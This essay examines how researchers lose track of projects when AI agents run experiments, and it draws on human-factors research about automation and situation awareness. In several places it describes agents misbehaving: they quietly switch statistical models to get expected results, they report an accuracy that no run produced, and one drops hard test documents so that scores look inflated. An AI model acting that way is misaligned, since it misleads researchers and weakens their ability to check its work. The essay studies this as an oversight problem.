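# Losing track of a research project when AI agents run the experiments and change the code

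## Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a system, what it means for their goal, and what will probably happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea mainly for pilots and the operators of industrial plants. They found that people who supervise an automatic system often know less about its state than people who run it by hand, and so perform worse when the automation fails and they have to take over. Machine-learning researchers are now in a similar position, because AI agents can edit their code, change settings and launch experiments while the researchers do something else. No published experiment seems to have measured how well researchers keep track of such a project. The evidence instead comes from people at cockpit-style simulators, students,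 and software developers who work with coding agents.

Suppose a researcher training a small language model tells an agent one evening to reduce the model's error, lets it edit any file in the project, and goes home. By morning the agent has run about a hundred experiments and kept fourteen changes to the code, and the error has dropped by a third. She had hoped for a few percent, so she suspects a fault rather than a real improvement, but she wrote none of the changes and doesn't know which to look at first.

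The suspicious result is a hypothetical example, but people do work this way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days with training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, and that these changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, left the same system running overnight on his company's data.

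### The parts of an agent-run experiment

In this setting, an agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, by editing files, running commands and launching experiments. Its task is to train a language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training means feeding the program text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the values to make its predictions slightly better.

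A run is one execution of an experiment, with a particular version of the code, configuration and data. The configuration is the set of choices that define the run, including the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), the data filter (which texts go into training), the random seed (a number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the texts) and the evaluation set (texts kept out of training and used to score the model afterwards).

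Karpathy's system, autoresearch, is about as simple as such a set-up can be. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, describes its cycle. The researcher writes a short file of directions and walks away. The agent edits the training code, trains for exactly five minutes, scores the model, keeps or reverts the change, and starts again, completing twelve runs an hour and about a hundred a night. The score is the number of bits per byte the model would need to encode the evaluation text, which is −log₂(*p*)/*n* for a text of *n* bytes to which the model assigns probability *p*. Lower is better. Each kept change becomes the starting point for the next, so the hundredth run can build on a dozen earlier edits.

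The researcher in the example has three kinds of record of the agent's overnight work. A commit is a saved set of changes to the codebase, with its place in the version history. A diff shows the lines that a change added or removed. The trajectory is the full log of the agent's messages, actions and outputs during the task. She has plenty of information, with fourteen diffs and a whole night's trajectory to read, but she doesn't yet understand what it means as a whole.

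### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness is the standard one, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Suppose the agent caused the strange result by committing a change that loosened the data filter, which let copies of the evaluation texts into the training data.

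At level 1, perception, the researcher notices that the data filter in run 42 differs from the one in run 41. At level 2, comprehension, she understands that the old filter kept the evaluation texts out of training, so the model has now trained on them and part of its low error comes from memorization. At level 3, projection, she expects every later run that builds on this commit to show the same misleadingly low error, and the gain to shrink when she tests the model on text it hasn't seen.

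The higher levels depend on the lower ones, but looking is not enough to reach them. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) argue in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* that to monitor a situation adequately, a driver has to attend to it and also understand how it will develop. By that standard, someone who scrolls through fourteen diffs and recognises each changed line has reached level 1 and perhaps no further.

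*Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley's presentation to pilots and engineers, places situation awareness before decisions and decisions before performance. This separation matters for measurement because people can choose badly even when well informed, or get lucky when they aren't. The slides also cite accident reviews that found poor situation awareness to be the leading cause among 175 military aviation mishaps and a major cause in 88% of the airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 that involved human error. These figures deserve some caution because reviewers reached them after the accidents, when it is easy to see what a crew should have known.

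### What goes wrong when people leave the loop

The "loop" is the control loop of engineering: sense the state of a system, act on it, sense the result. Merat and colleagues trace the phrase to a patent for automated aircraft control, filed in 1972, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the human controller out of the loop. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the slower or worse takeover, when automation fails, of a person who had been supervising it instead of doing the task. (A takeover is the moment when a person resumes direct control of delegated work.)

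Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, write that operators outside the loop are often slower to respond to a malfunction. They may also not know which corrective action the system needs, and they may have forgotten the manual skills to carry it out. In one of their examples, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific was gradually losing power in an engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet.

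Endsley attributes the out-of-the-loop problem to the loss of skill and the loss of situation awareness. Skill fades over months of disuse, but a researcher can lose awareness overnight when agents change her project, even if she programs as well as she did the day before. The subject here is the loss of awareness. Skill is relevant where it limits what a person can understand, and so is cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

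Endsley gives three causes for the loss of awareness. First, people come to trust a reliable machine and are poor at watching it for long. Second, automation changes the feedback they get. A researcher who launches her own runs sees occasional warnings, but when an agent launches them, she may see only a table of scores the next morning. Third, people process actions more passively when they follow someone else's than when they have to choose them. Endsley and Kiris, reporting an experiment in 1995, thought this passivity was the most likely cause.

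Endsley's main illustration is the crash near Cali, Colombia. The crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late change of runway and entered the letter R in the flight computer, meaning a navigation point called Rozo. In the computer's database R stood for Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. The crew took over a minute to notice they were off course and several more to work out what the automation was doing. Endsley classes this as a loss of level 2. They then turned back towards the right course, but the aircraft had kept descending the whole time, and although they knew their altitude, they gave no sign of knowing how close the ground was. A researcher who restores the data filter without asking what else changed overnight would be making the same kind of mistake, with far less serious consequences.

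### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave an earlier and more general account of why takeover goes badly. She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the machine and step in when conditions are abnormal. They get the hardest cases, but automation has taken away the routine work that gave them practice.

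Bainbridge then describes what operators need when they take over from automation, starting with manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while someone out of practice makes it swing around the target and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the clumsy correction is to blame. Operators also need long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which they develop only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. Finally, they need a running picture of the present state, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out rather than raw readings. An operator who must act at once after an automatic failure has no time to build that picture. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process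 was doing.

Monitoring cannot fill the gap either, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the machine makes decisions faster than the operator can, using more factors, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. A researcher reading a table of a hundred scores is in roughly the same position.

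The most successful automatic systems seldom need a person to step in, yet they may require the most training for that person. The first generation of supervisors may also do deceptively well, because they learned the process by hand and rely on skills that their successors will not have.

It is debatable how far Bainbridge's argument applies to research code. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, and supported the steps of the argument with studies but did not test it as a whole. Much of its force comes from time pressure, and Bainbridge concludes that people without that pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The paper recommends shutting the system down where that is simple and cheap. A researcher can usually stop the agent and spend the morning reading, which a pilot can't do in the air. But a plant operator returns to the same pipes and valves, while the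 agent may have rewritten parts of the researcher's project, leaving her with more to catch up on.

### Supervising, and being in, on or out of the loop

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called the work of directing a semi-automatic system "supervisory control", and broke it into five stages.

| Stage | What the supervisor does | The overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the strategy | She decides to lower the error without enlarging the model |
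| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions | She writes the agent's directions |
| Monitor | Watches the system and judges its progress | She could read scores and diffs as they arrive, but she is asleep |
| Intervene | Revises the instructions or takes direct control | She stops the agent and opens the code |
| Learn | Draws lessons for the next plan | She forbids changes to the data filter |

The stages form loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen within monitoring, an intervention leads back to new instructions, and learning informs the next plan at longer intervals. The list of stages varies, and a text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has six functions, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. When a result merely looks wrong, diagnosis may well be most of the work.

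Sheridan had autopilots and industrial robots in mind, which carry out what a person has specified, whereas coding agents choose much of the method themselves. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, and asked them to draw how they supervised. Teaching at the outset had mostly merged into planning, because a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. The developers also described a waiting stage, absent from Sheridan's scheme, when they left the agent alone and did other work or, in one case, watched YouTube. They then reviewed the result in a separate stage by reading diffs, running tests and trying it out. The learning stage in Sheridan's scheme had changed as well. Developers put lessons into files that guide the agent next time, which is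 sensible, but they may not remember those lessons themselves.

The participants were mostly software developers, with some graduate students and a machine-learning engineer, and 40 minutes is much shorter than a night. But waiting and then reviewing is also the pattern of an overnight project. Park and colleagues went on to analyse 102 Reddit discussion threads and found three demands that ran through the whole process, one of which was keeping an understanding of the agents' work.

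Merat and colleagues define three relations a driver can have to the loop, which help distinguish waiting from monitoring. The definitions came from a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan. A driver in the loop is in physical control of the vehicle and is monitoring the situation. A driver on the loop has given up physical control but still monitors. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these as regions of a continuum rather than separate states.

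When the driving terms are applied to experiments, a researcher is in the loop if she edits the code herself and follows the results. She is on the loop if she lets the agent edit but reads and understands the changes as they come. She is out of the loop if she is asleep at home, or if she sits at her desk approving every change unread. The analogy is imperfect because a driver's loop takes from fractions of a second to minutes, while an experiment may give nothing new for hours, so a researcher can look away for a while without losing track of the project. Even for driving, the claim that more automation weakens a person's ability to intervene was common but still lacked concrete evidence, according to Merat and colleagues.

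Merat and colleagues also distinguish a driver who drifts out of the loop from one whom the designer has deliberately taken out of it. Overnight research is a deliberate case, since nobody expects the researcher to stay up and watch. For cars, Merat and colleagues left open whether a driver can safely go back into the loop without first monitoring for a while. A researcher can at least make time for that monitoring by reading before she edits.

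## What happened to operators when automation failed in experiments

The idea that passivity makes people lose track of an automated task comes largely from an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, which is a program that recommends decisions by applying rules, usually drawn from specialists. Endsley and Kiris varied how much say the person had, from deciding alone to leaving the decision entirely to the system. In between, the system might recommend an option, act once the person agreed, or act unless the person objected.

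When the expert system failed in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people had to make the decisions themselves. Those whose situation awareness had been low took longer to decide. Performance suffered most after full automation and less when people had kept some control, so Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation.

People knew the basic facts of the situation (level 1) about as well as before, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the decision (level 2). This pattern is a good reason to suspect passive processing. People who had stopped watching, out of boredom or trust in the machine, or who were getting poorer feedback, should have missed some of the facts too. A person who only approves a machine's route doesn't have to weigh one consideration against another, as they would when choosing the route themselves.

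The experiment could show little more than a likely cause, because Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people had and inferred their mental processes from the results. The harm they measured was also a delay, which matters little to a researcher who has time to spare and eventually gets the right answer.

### Measuring awareness by freezing the task

Endsley also devised the best-known test of what an operator knows, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the situation, and checks the answers against the simulator's record. An experimenter could similarly freeze the researcher's project at run 42, close her laptop, and ask her which data filter the run is using (level 1), whether its score is comparable with yesterday's (level 2), and what the next run will probably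 show (level 3).

The random timing makes it hard to prepare, and every answer can be checked against the record. People can't report what they don't know they have missed, so asking them how aware they feel would be easier but would not reveal those gaps.

SAGAT has limits. It needs a task that can be paused, and it tests memory, because the screens are blank. An operator who looks up readings when she needs them may score badly and still do the job well. This is a bigger problem for software than for flying. A researcher can find the learning rate in a few seconds, so forgetting it hardly matters. Not knowing that a changed filter has made two scores incomparable is much more serious, because she then has no reason to look anything up. The experimenter also chooses the questions, and so decides in advance what is worth knowing.

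### Ten ways to share a task with a computer

Designers can automate a system further by having a computer suggest a plan, choose it or carry it out, and Kaber and Endsley tested these separately. They divided control of a system into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. The person monitors alone at the first level, the computer monitors alone at the last, and they share the monitoring at the other eight.

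| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
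| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An agent that proposes several changes and lets the researcher pick one is at about level 7. The overnight agent is at level 10 while the researcher is asleep.

Thirty university students tried the levels of automation in a simple computer game. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and the students were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, Kaber and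 Endsley froze the game and asked SAGAT questions.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer helped with the planning. They missed the fewest boxes at levels 7 and 8, where the computer generated the options alone or with them, and the most under manual control. The best level for normal work therefore depended on whether dealing with more boxes mattered more than missing fewer.

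Recovery followed a different pattern. Students who had been working at level 3 or level 8 took longest to regain control after a failure, and then handled the fewest boxes. Both levels let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that these students had been concentrating on future boxes and had lost track of the current state of the game. Level 3 is near the bottom of the scale, and the student still makes every decision, so making the decisions was not enough to protect a person who had handed over the execution. A researcher who writes a hundred configurations herself and queues them all to run overnight might have the same trouble, even without an agent.

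The SAGAT results contradict the 1995 experiment. The levels of automation differed significantly only on comprehension questions, and students understood the game better when the computer selected the options or helped select them. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, because students who didn't have to choose had more time to look. Both results may be right, since choosing uses up time people need to understand a fast game but may help them understand a slower problem. Reviewing fourteen diffs on a quiet morning seems closer to the slower problem, though neither experiment tested anything like it.

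Endsley and Kaber's journal article, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), appears to report the same experiment. Its main conclusion is that automating implementation helped people most, but only in normal conditions, and that people taken out of implementation recovered less well when the automation failed. In a machine-learning project, implementation means editing the code and launching the runs, which is the work most people want an agent to do.

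Kaber and Endsley measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not show that a particular student recovered badly because of losing track at that moment. The failures were also obvious, so the students knew when they had to take over. The researcher with the suspicious result has to decide for herself whether anything has failed.

### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In their scheme, the degree of automation rises when a machine does more of one stage of the work or takes on a later stage. They illustrate the four stages with medical equipment, which might alert staff to abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the treatment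 through an automatic pump.

Onnasch and colleagues expected that more automation would help operators while it worked and hurt them more when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of conditions agrees if the one with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome, such as performance, and disagrees if it ranks lower. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree, then τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), apart from an adjustment for ties. A value of 1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means that it worsened with every step, and values near 0 mean that there was no consistent trend. They then averaged the values across experiments.

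| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. Five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown found that people did worse with more automation. The results for awareness were more mixed, with a fall in five experiments, no change in four and a rise in two. The average effect on awareness was only just statistically significant, and Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about it.

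The values varied widely between experiments. In Endsley and Kiris's, they were −0.84 for both awareness and performance after a failure, so both fell as automation increased, close to a perfect lumberjack effect. In Endsley and Kaber's ten-level experiment, the value for awareness was 0.60, so awareness rose with automation, and the value for performance after a failure was almost exactly zero. Recovery in that experiment depended on which function the computer had taken over, which a single ranking from less to more automation can't capture.

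Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could use only the order of the conditions, and they counted differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that people do worse at taking over from more automated systems, but it doesn't show whether they take a second longer or make twice as many mistakes.

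The measure of awareness has a further weakness. Some experiments used SAGAT or questionnaires, but in others Onnasch and colleagues inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice without noticing. Poor awareness may well cause such errors, but the data can't show this if the errors are also the evidence for poor awareness.

Onnasch and colleagues then found that automation becomes especially risky when it goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggest that choosing an action helps people remember and understand the situation, which is close to what Endsley and Kiris had argued. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping people partly involved in choosing and carrying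 out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

This boundary, which designers often cite, is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin and the −0.90 figure is fragile. Only two of the six experiments have any result for performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference in performance between having the person do the selecting and having the computer do it. If the boundary holds, it would help people decide what to delegate to an agent. A tool that collects logs and plots curves would be on the safe side, while an agent that picks the next experiment would not.

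In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. None of the experiments included a failure in the training, although other research had found that experiencing one in training changes how people work with automation. Most of the evidence up to 2014 therefore comes from novices who were doing an unfamiliar task when the automation failed for the first time.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

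The lumberjack effect may not hold for experts doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with licensed crews who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automated support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload, and the crews coped with failures equally well at every degree of automation. They concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

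*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of conference slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes four studies in nuclear simulators. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. They had never seen a system control the whole plant. The researchers searched all the performance data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which operators had stayed in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred.

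Another study, from 1998, raises doubts about the concept of a level of automation. Three specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done and how often operators had stepped in for them. They could not reproduce the specialists' judgement, and by counting in different ways they could justify almost any order. Rating an agent's night of work would pose a similar problem, because the rating could be based on the number of edits, the hours without supervision, or the few choices that determined the result.

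The slides also compare six experiments in complex settings, most of them with military personnel, air traffic controllers, pilots or reactor operators. Of the five that measured situation awareness, four found that automation had no effect on it and one found an improvement. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued elsewhere that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so no amount of data from simple systems will predict how people perform in complex ones.

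Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, three of the four people behind the meta-analysis, defended it with Angelina Sebok in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They object first that the automation in the reactor experiment never failed. The crews were using a computerized system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief equipment. The "failure" was a valve that did not close, while the support system went on working. A working system that helps people manage faults should not be expected to make them worse at it. The experiment would have tested the lumberjack effect only if the support system had stopped or given wrong advice.

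The objection is hard to answer, and the 2018 slides give it some support. In the table comparing six experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning entered what appears to be the same null result under routine performance and left blank the column for performance after an automation failure.

Wickens and colleagues also criticize the measure of awareness. On the questionnaire, operators judged how important various readings were in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what someone needs to know in a takeover. SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew the position. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated this criticism in their slides, noting that the questionnaire's scores had differed between scenarios and that it had worked well in another experiment. That shows the questionnaire measures something,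 but it could still be measuring general knowledge of the plant.

The operators' self-reports fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. They reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues reply that the questions directly addressed the point in dispute. Self-reports are weak evidence, as the case for SAGAT implies, but these are still interesting because licensed operators felt a loss that the other measures missed.

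The remaining complaints are about the experiment's design. Each condition had eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a real difference. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could check whether automation had helped in normal conditions and hurt in bad ones. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few experts, and they say the question of complex workplaces is still open.

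The critics seem right that the reactor experiment does not show that experts are safe from the out-of-the-loop problem, because it did not take their automation away. But the critics don't have much data on experts either. Studies have found fairly consistently that novices doing simple tasks tend to take over worse after more automation, and less consistently that they lose awareness while the automation is running. The size of the effect is unknown.

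Researchers who use agents are not quite like either the students or the reactor crews. The one in the example is an expert in machine learning and has far more time than a student chasing boxes. But the reactor crews' automation followed established procedures for a plant they knew, while her agent chose its own steps and changed the code as it went. She may understand language models very well but be new to the version of the project she finds in the morning.

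## What a researcher has to know about a project that agents are changing

To take over a machine-learning project from agents, a researcher has to know the current version of the code, the configuration of each run, the data and the evaluation set, which runs are still going, which ones failed, how the saved models were derived from one another, and why the agents made their choices. No single screen shows all of this, whereas a student who had lost track in Kaber and Endsley's game could still see every box on one screen.

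The evidence on how these facts go missing comes from engineers who build research agents and tracking software, an economist who read the logs of his own agents, and one AI company's figures about itself. None of them measured what a researcher knew about a project at a given moment, which SAGAT measures for pilots.

### Seven parts of a project's state

The table sorts the seven parts by Endsley's three levels. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's adjustable values that a researcher can test or continue training from.

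| Part | Level 1: what is there | Level 2: what it means | Level 3: what to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | Which commit each run used | Whether a change in the code explains a change in the score | Which later runs will have the same fault |
| Configuration | Each run's learning rate, seed and other settings | Whether two runs differ only in the setting under study | What another change to that setting would do |
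| Data and evaluation set | What the model trained on and what it faced in the test | Whether two scores are comparable | Whether the gain will hold on new data |
| Runs in progress | What is running, and on which commit | Whether the run still answers a useful question | When the result will arrive and what it could change |
| Failed runs | What crashed or scored badly | Whether the idea was bad or only the attempt | Whether a second attempt is worth the computing time |
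| Links between checkpoints | Which checkpoint each model started from | Which models share a fault | How much retraining a bad early model will cause |
| Reasons for decisions | What the agent tried and rejected | Whether the evidence supported the choice | What the agent will probably try next |

An experiment tracker already collects much of the information in the level 1 column by recording the settings, scores, commit and software environment of every run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls experiment trackers the most mature tool for making results reproducible. The researcher still has to work out the other two columns herself, and she can only do so if the first one is right.

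### How each part goes out of date without an error message

Most of the ways to lose track of a project don't stop the program with an error, as a missing file would. For example, a program keeps running when a score no longer means what it meant the day before.

Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, illustrate several of them with an imaginary researcher whose agent is studying an image classifier. In one case, she interrupts the agent halfway through a change to two files. The training script already uses a new division of the data into training and test images, but the evaluation script still uses the old one. Both scripts still run, but every accuracy measured from then on is meaningless because the test images include some that the model was trained on. In another case, two agents rewrite the same training script, and one overwrites the other's work. Both times, the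 researcher may correctly remember what she asked for but be wrong about what the code now does.

Even after a researcher has a mistake corrected, the agent may bring it back. In Kim and Ailamaki's invented example, the researcher notices a mistake in how the evaluation prepares its images and has the agent fix it. A week later, the conversation has grown too long for the agent's language model, so the software shortens it to a summary. The agent then rewrites that step from memory and repeats the mistake. The researcher's belief that the step is correct is now outdated, but she formed it by checking carefully, so she has little reason to check again. Kim and Ailamaki use the example to argue for a system they designed, but the same events could happen with an ordinary agent and a careful researcher.

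A run's **configuration** can change even when the configuration file doesn't. If the file doesn't set how many texts the model processes at once, the program uses its default, say 32. If an agent then raises the default to 64, the same file produces a different run. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for people who use large shared computers, warns that spreadsheets and improvised text logs make it hard to tell which configuration produced a result. It recommends that software record the configuration, data version, commit, random seed and library versions during every run. This record would show the new default only if it included the values the run used, not just a copy of the file.

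Automatic records can also be wrong. A tracker might store the latest commit while the agent runs the code with an uncommitted edit. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out more generally that a provenance record, which shows the code, configuration, data and earlier runs behind a result, doesn't guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran.

When the **data** changes, whatever the researcher has derived from it goes out of date. In Kim and Ailamaki's example, a researcher improves the script that makes altered copies of her training images. The model trained on the old copies is now outdated, and so are its score and its comparison with the baseline. Results that never depended on the script are still valid, but she can only identify them if she knows what each result came from. Otherwise she has to run everything again or risk keeping a conclusion that no longer holds. The **evaluation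 set** is the most dangerous part to lose track of, because a change to it alters how she measures all the other parts.

**Runs in progress** cause confusion because the code can change before they finish. Suppose an agent launches a run at seven in the morning, the researcher fixes a bug at nine, and the result arrives at eleven. The result appears below the fix in the table, although the run used the faulty code. The researcher needs to know which commit the run started from, and she can't tell that from the order of the results.

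Failed runs tend to disappear from a project's record. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) lists a missing record of a crashed run among the things that can go wrong when agents experiment. Sometimes failures are left out of the code's history by design. In the research programme that *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes, the agent made one commit for each hypothesis it accepted and removed the rejected ones from the code. It described the rejected ones in a research log, which eventually grew longer than the agent could attend to, so it wrote a shorter document of "empirical laws" to read alongside the log. A person who relied on the version history would miss the rejected hypotheses, and the shorter document would give them only the agent's conclusions.

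The number of failures also affects how strong the evidence from a success is. Suppose forty runs each produce a model with a true accuracy of 71%, and each model is tested on the same 1,000 questions. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best of the forty would still score about 74% by luck. The advantage would be smaller if the models tended to miss the same questions, as they usually do. A researcher who sees only the best score and doesn't know about the other 39 runs can't allow for this.

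### Why ordinary logs lose the links between experiments

Later models are often trained from earlier checkpoints, so a fault in one checkpoint can spread to every checkpoint trained from it. A chronological list of runs doesn't show which checkpoint each run started from. For example, run 30 may continue from run 12 and be unrelated to run 29.

Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, ran into this problem while building a system in which several agents try to improve a language model at the same time. The agents submit experiments in parallel and continue from one another's checkpoints, and other agents later have to verify how a score was produced. Du and colleagues argue that unstructured logs and run-by-run tracking are not enough for this, because they don't show how experiments depend on one another and don't let an agent find the earlier work relevant to a new experiment.

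Their system stores each experiment as a record *z* = (θ_in, *a*, θ_out, *e*), where θ_in is the checkpoint the experiment started from, *a* is what the agent did to it, including the data and configuration, θ_out is the checkpoint that came out, and *e* is the evidence, such as scores and reviewers' findings. A link joins two records when one experiment continues from the other's output. Agents can add records, links and evidence but can't remove a record. Anyone can follow the links back from a doubtful score to the original model, or forward from a bad checkpoint to everything that came from it.

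Du and colleagues tested the system on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents have to raise a small model's scores on seven tests. The average was 54.49 with the full system and 46.69 without the component that keeps these records. The difference can't be attributed to the records alone, because the same component also restricts what agents may do and manages their jobs. When Du and colleagues added the component to two existing agent programs, Claude Code's average rose from 43.68 to 51.25, but Codex's barely changed. Only other agents read the records, so the test didn't measure whether they would help a person follow the project better.

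Some developers keep similar records for both people and agents. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company's system in which every run has its own identifier, and staff can trace any checkpoint or evaluation result to the training run that produced it. The company's agents design and launch experiments through the same system. The report presents the builders' own account of good practice and doesn't compare the project with a less organized one.

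### An economist finds the reasons in the logs

The final version of an analysis seldom shows the options an agent decided against. In May 2026 the economist who writes the newsletter causalinf described giving several agents the same task, a study of the minimum wage, with slightly different hints about the effect to expect. He ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which stores a log of each session on the user's computer.

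In those logs, the economist saw an agent estimate the effect and then write that it would try a different statistical model because the effect was not what it had expected. Economists call this specification searching, where a specification is the choice of variables and method. It is a serious fault because someone who tries enough models can get the expected answer from almost any data set, and a reader who sees only the last model will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The agents still switched models "all under the hood" after the economist had required them to read a review article about the method that was full of warnings.

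This is one person's account of a study he had not yet published, and it gives no count of how often the agents did it. But it is a clear example of a researcher who knew the result and the code and lacked the fact that mattered most for interpreting them. He found that fact because he was studying how agents behave. Someone who only wanted to estimate the minimum wage's effect would have had little reason to open the logs.

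It is less clear how far to trust an agent's stated reasons. The economist treats the logs as a direct view of how agents decide, but Kim and Ailamaki consider a language model's text an unreliable report of what it did or knows. In their hypothetical example, an agent reports an accuracy of 94% that no run produced. A log that includes the commands and their output can still show which models the agent ran and in what order. That was enough to reveal the switching, whatever the agent's real reason for it.

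Reasons are also easier to understand next to the code they refer to. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that saves the agents' conversations and intermediate results at each step, and separately commits the code and data with a label for the same step. A reviewer can then see both what an agent was considering at a given step and what was on disk. With only the code, the reviewer would have to guess why a change was made.

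### An invented example of a misread result

The following example is invented, but each part of it could easily happen. A researcher has several agents working on a program that sorts documents into categories. When she leaves at six in the evening, the best model sorts 71% of the 1,000 test documents correctly. By nine the next morning, the agents have made 64 commits and completed 40 runs, and the best accuracy in the summary is 78%.

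At about eleven at night, one evaluation had run out of memory on some long documents. An agent got around this by skipping test documents above a certain length, and committed the change with an accurate message about saving memory. The change removed 300 of the 1,000 documents. The evaluation script divides correct answers by documents scored, so it kept producing percentages. No agent retested the old model, so its earlier score of 71% stayed in the table.

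| Test documents | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 710 correct (71%) | Not tested |
| The 700 that remain | 560 correct (80%) | 546 correct (78%) |
| The 300 that the agent removed | 150 correct (50%) | Not tested |

The long documents were hard to sort, and the old model got only half of them right. Without them, it would have scored 80%. On the documents that both models sorted, the new model scored 2 points lower than the old one, although it had appeared to score 7 points higher overall.

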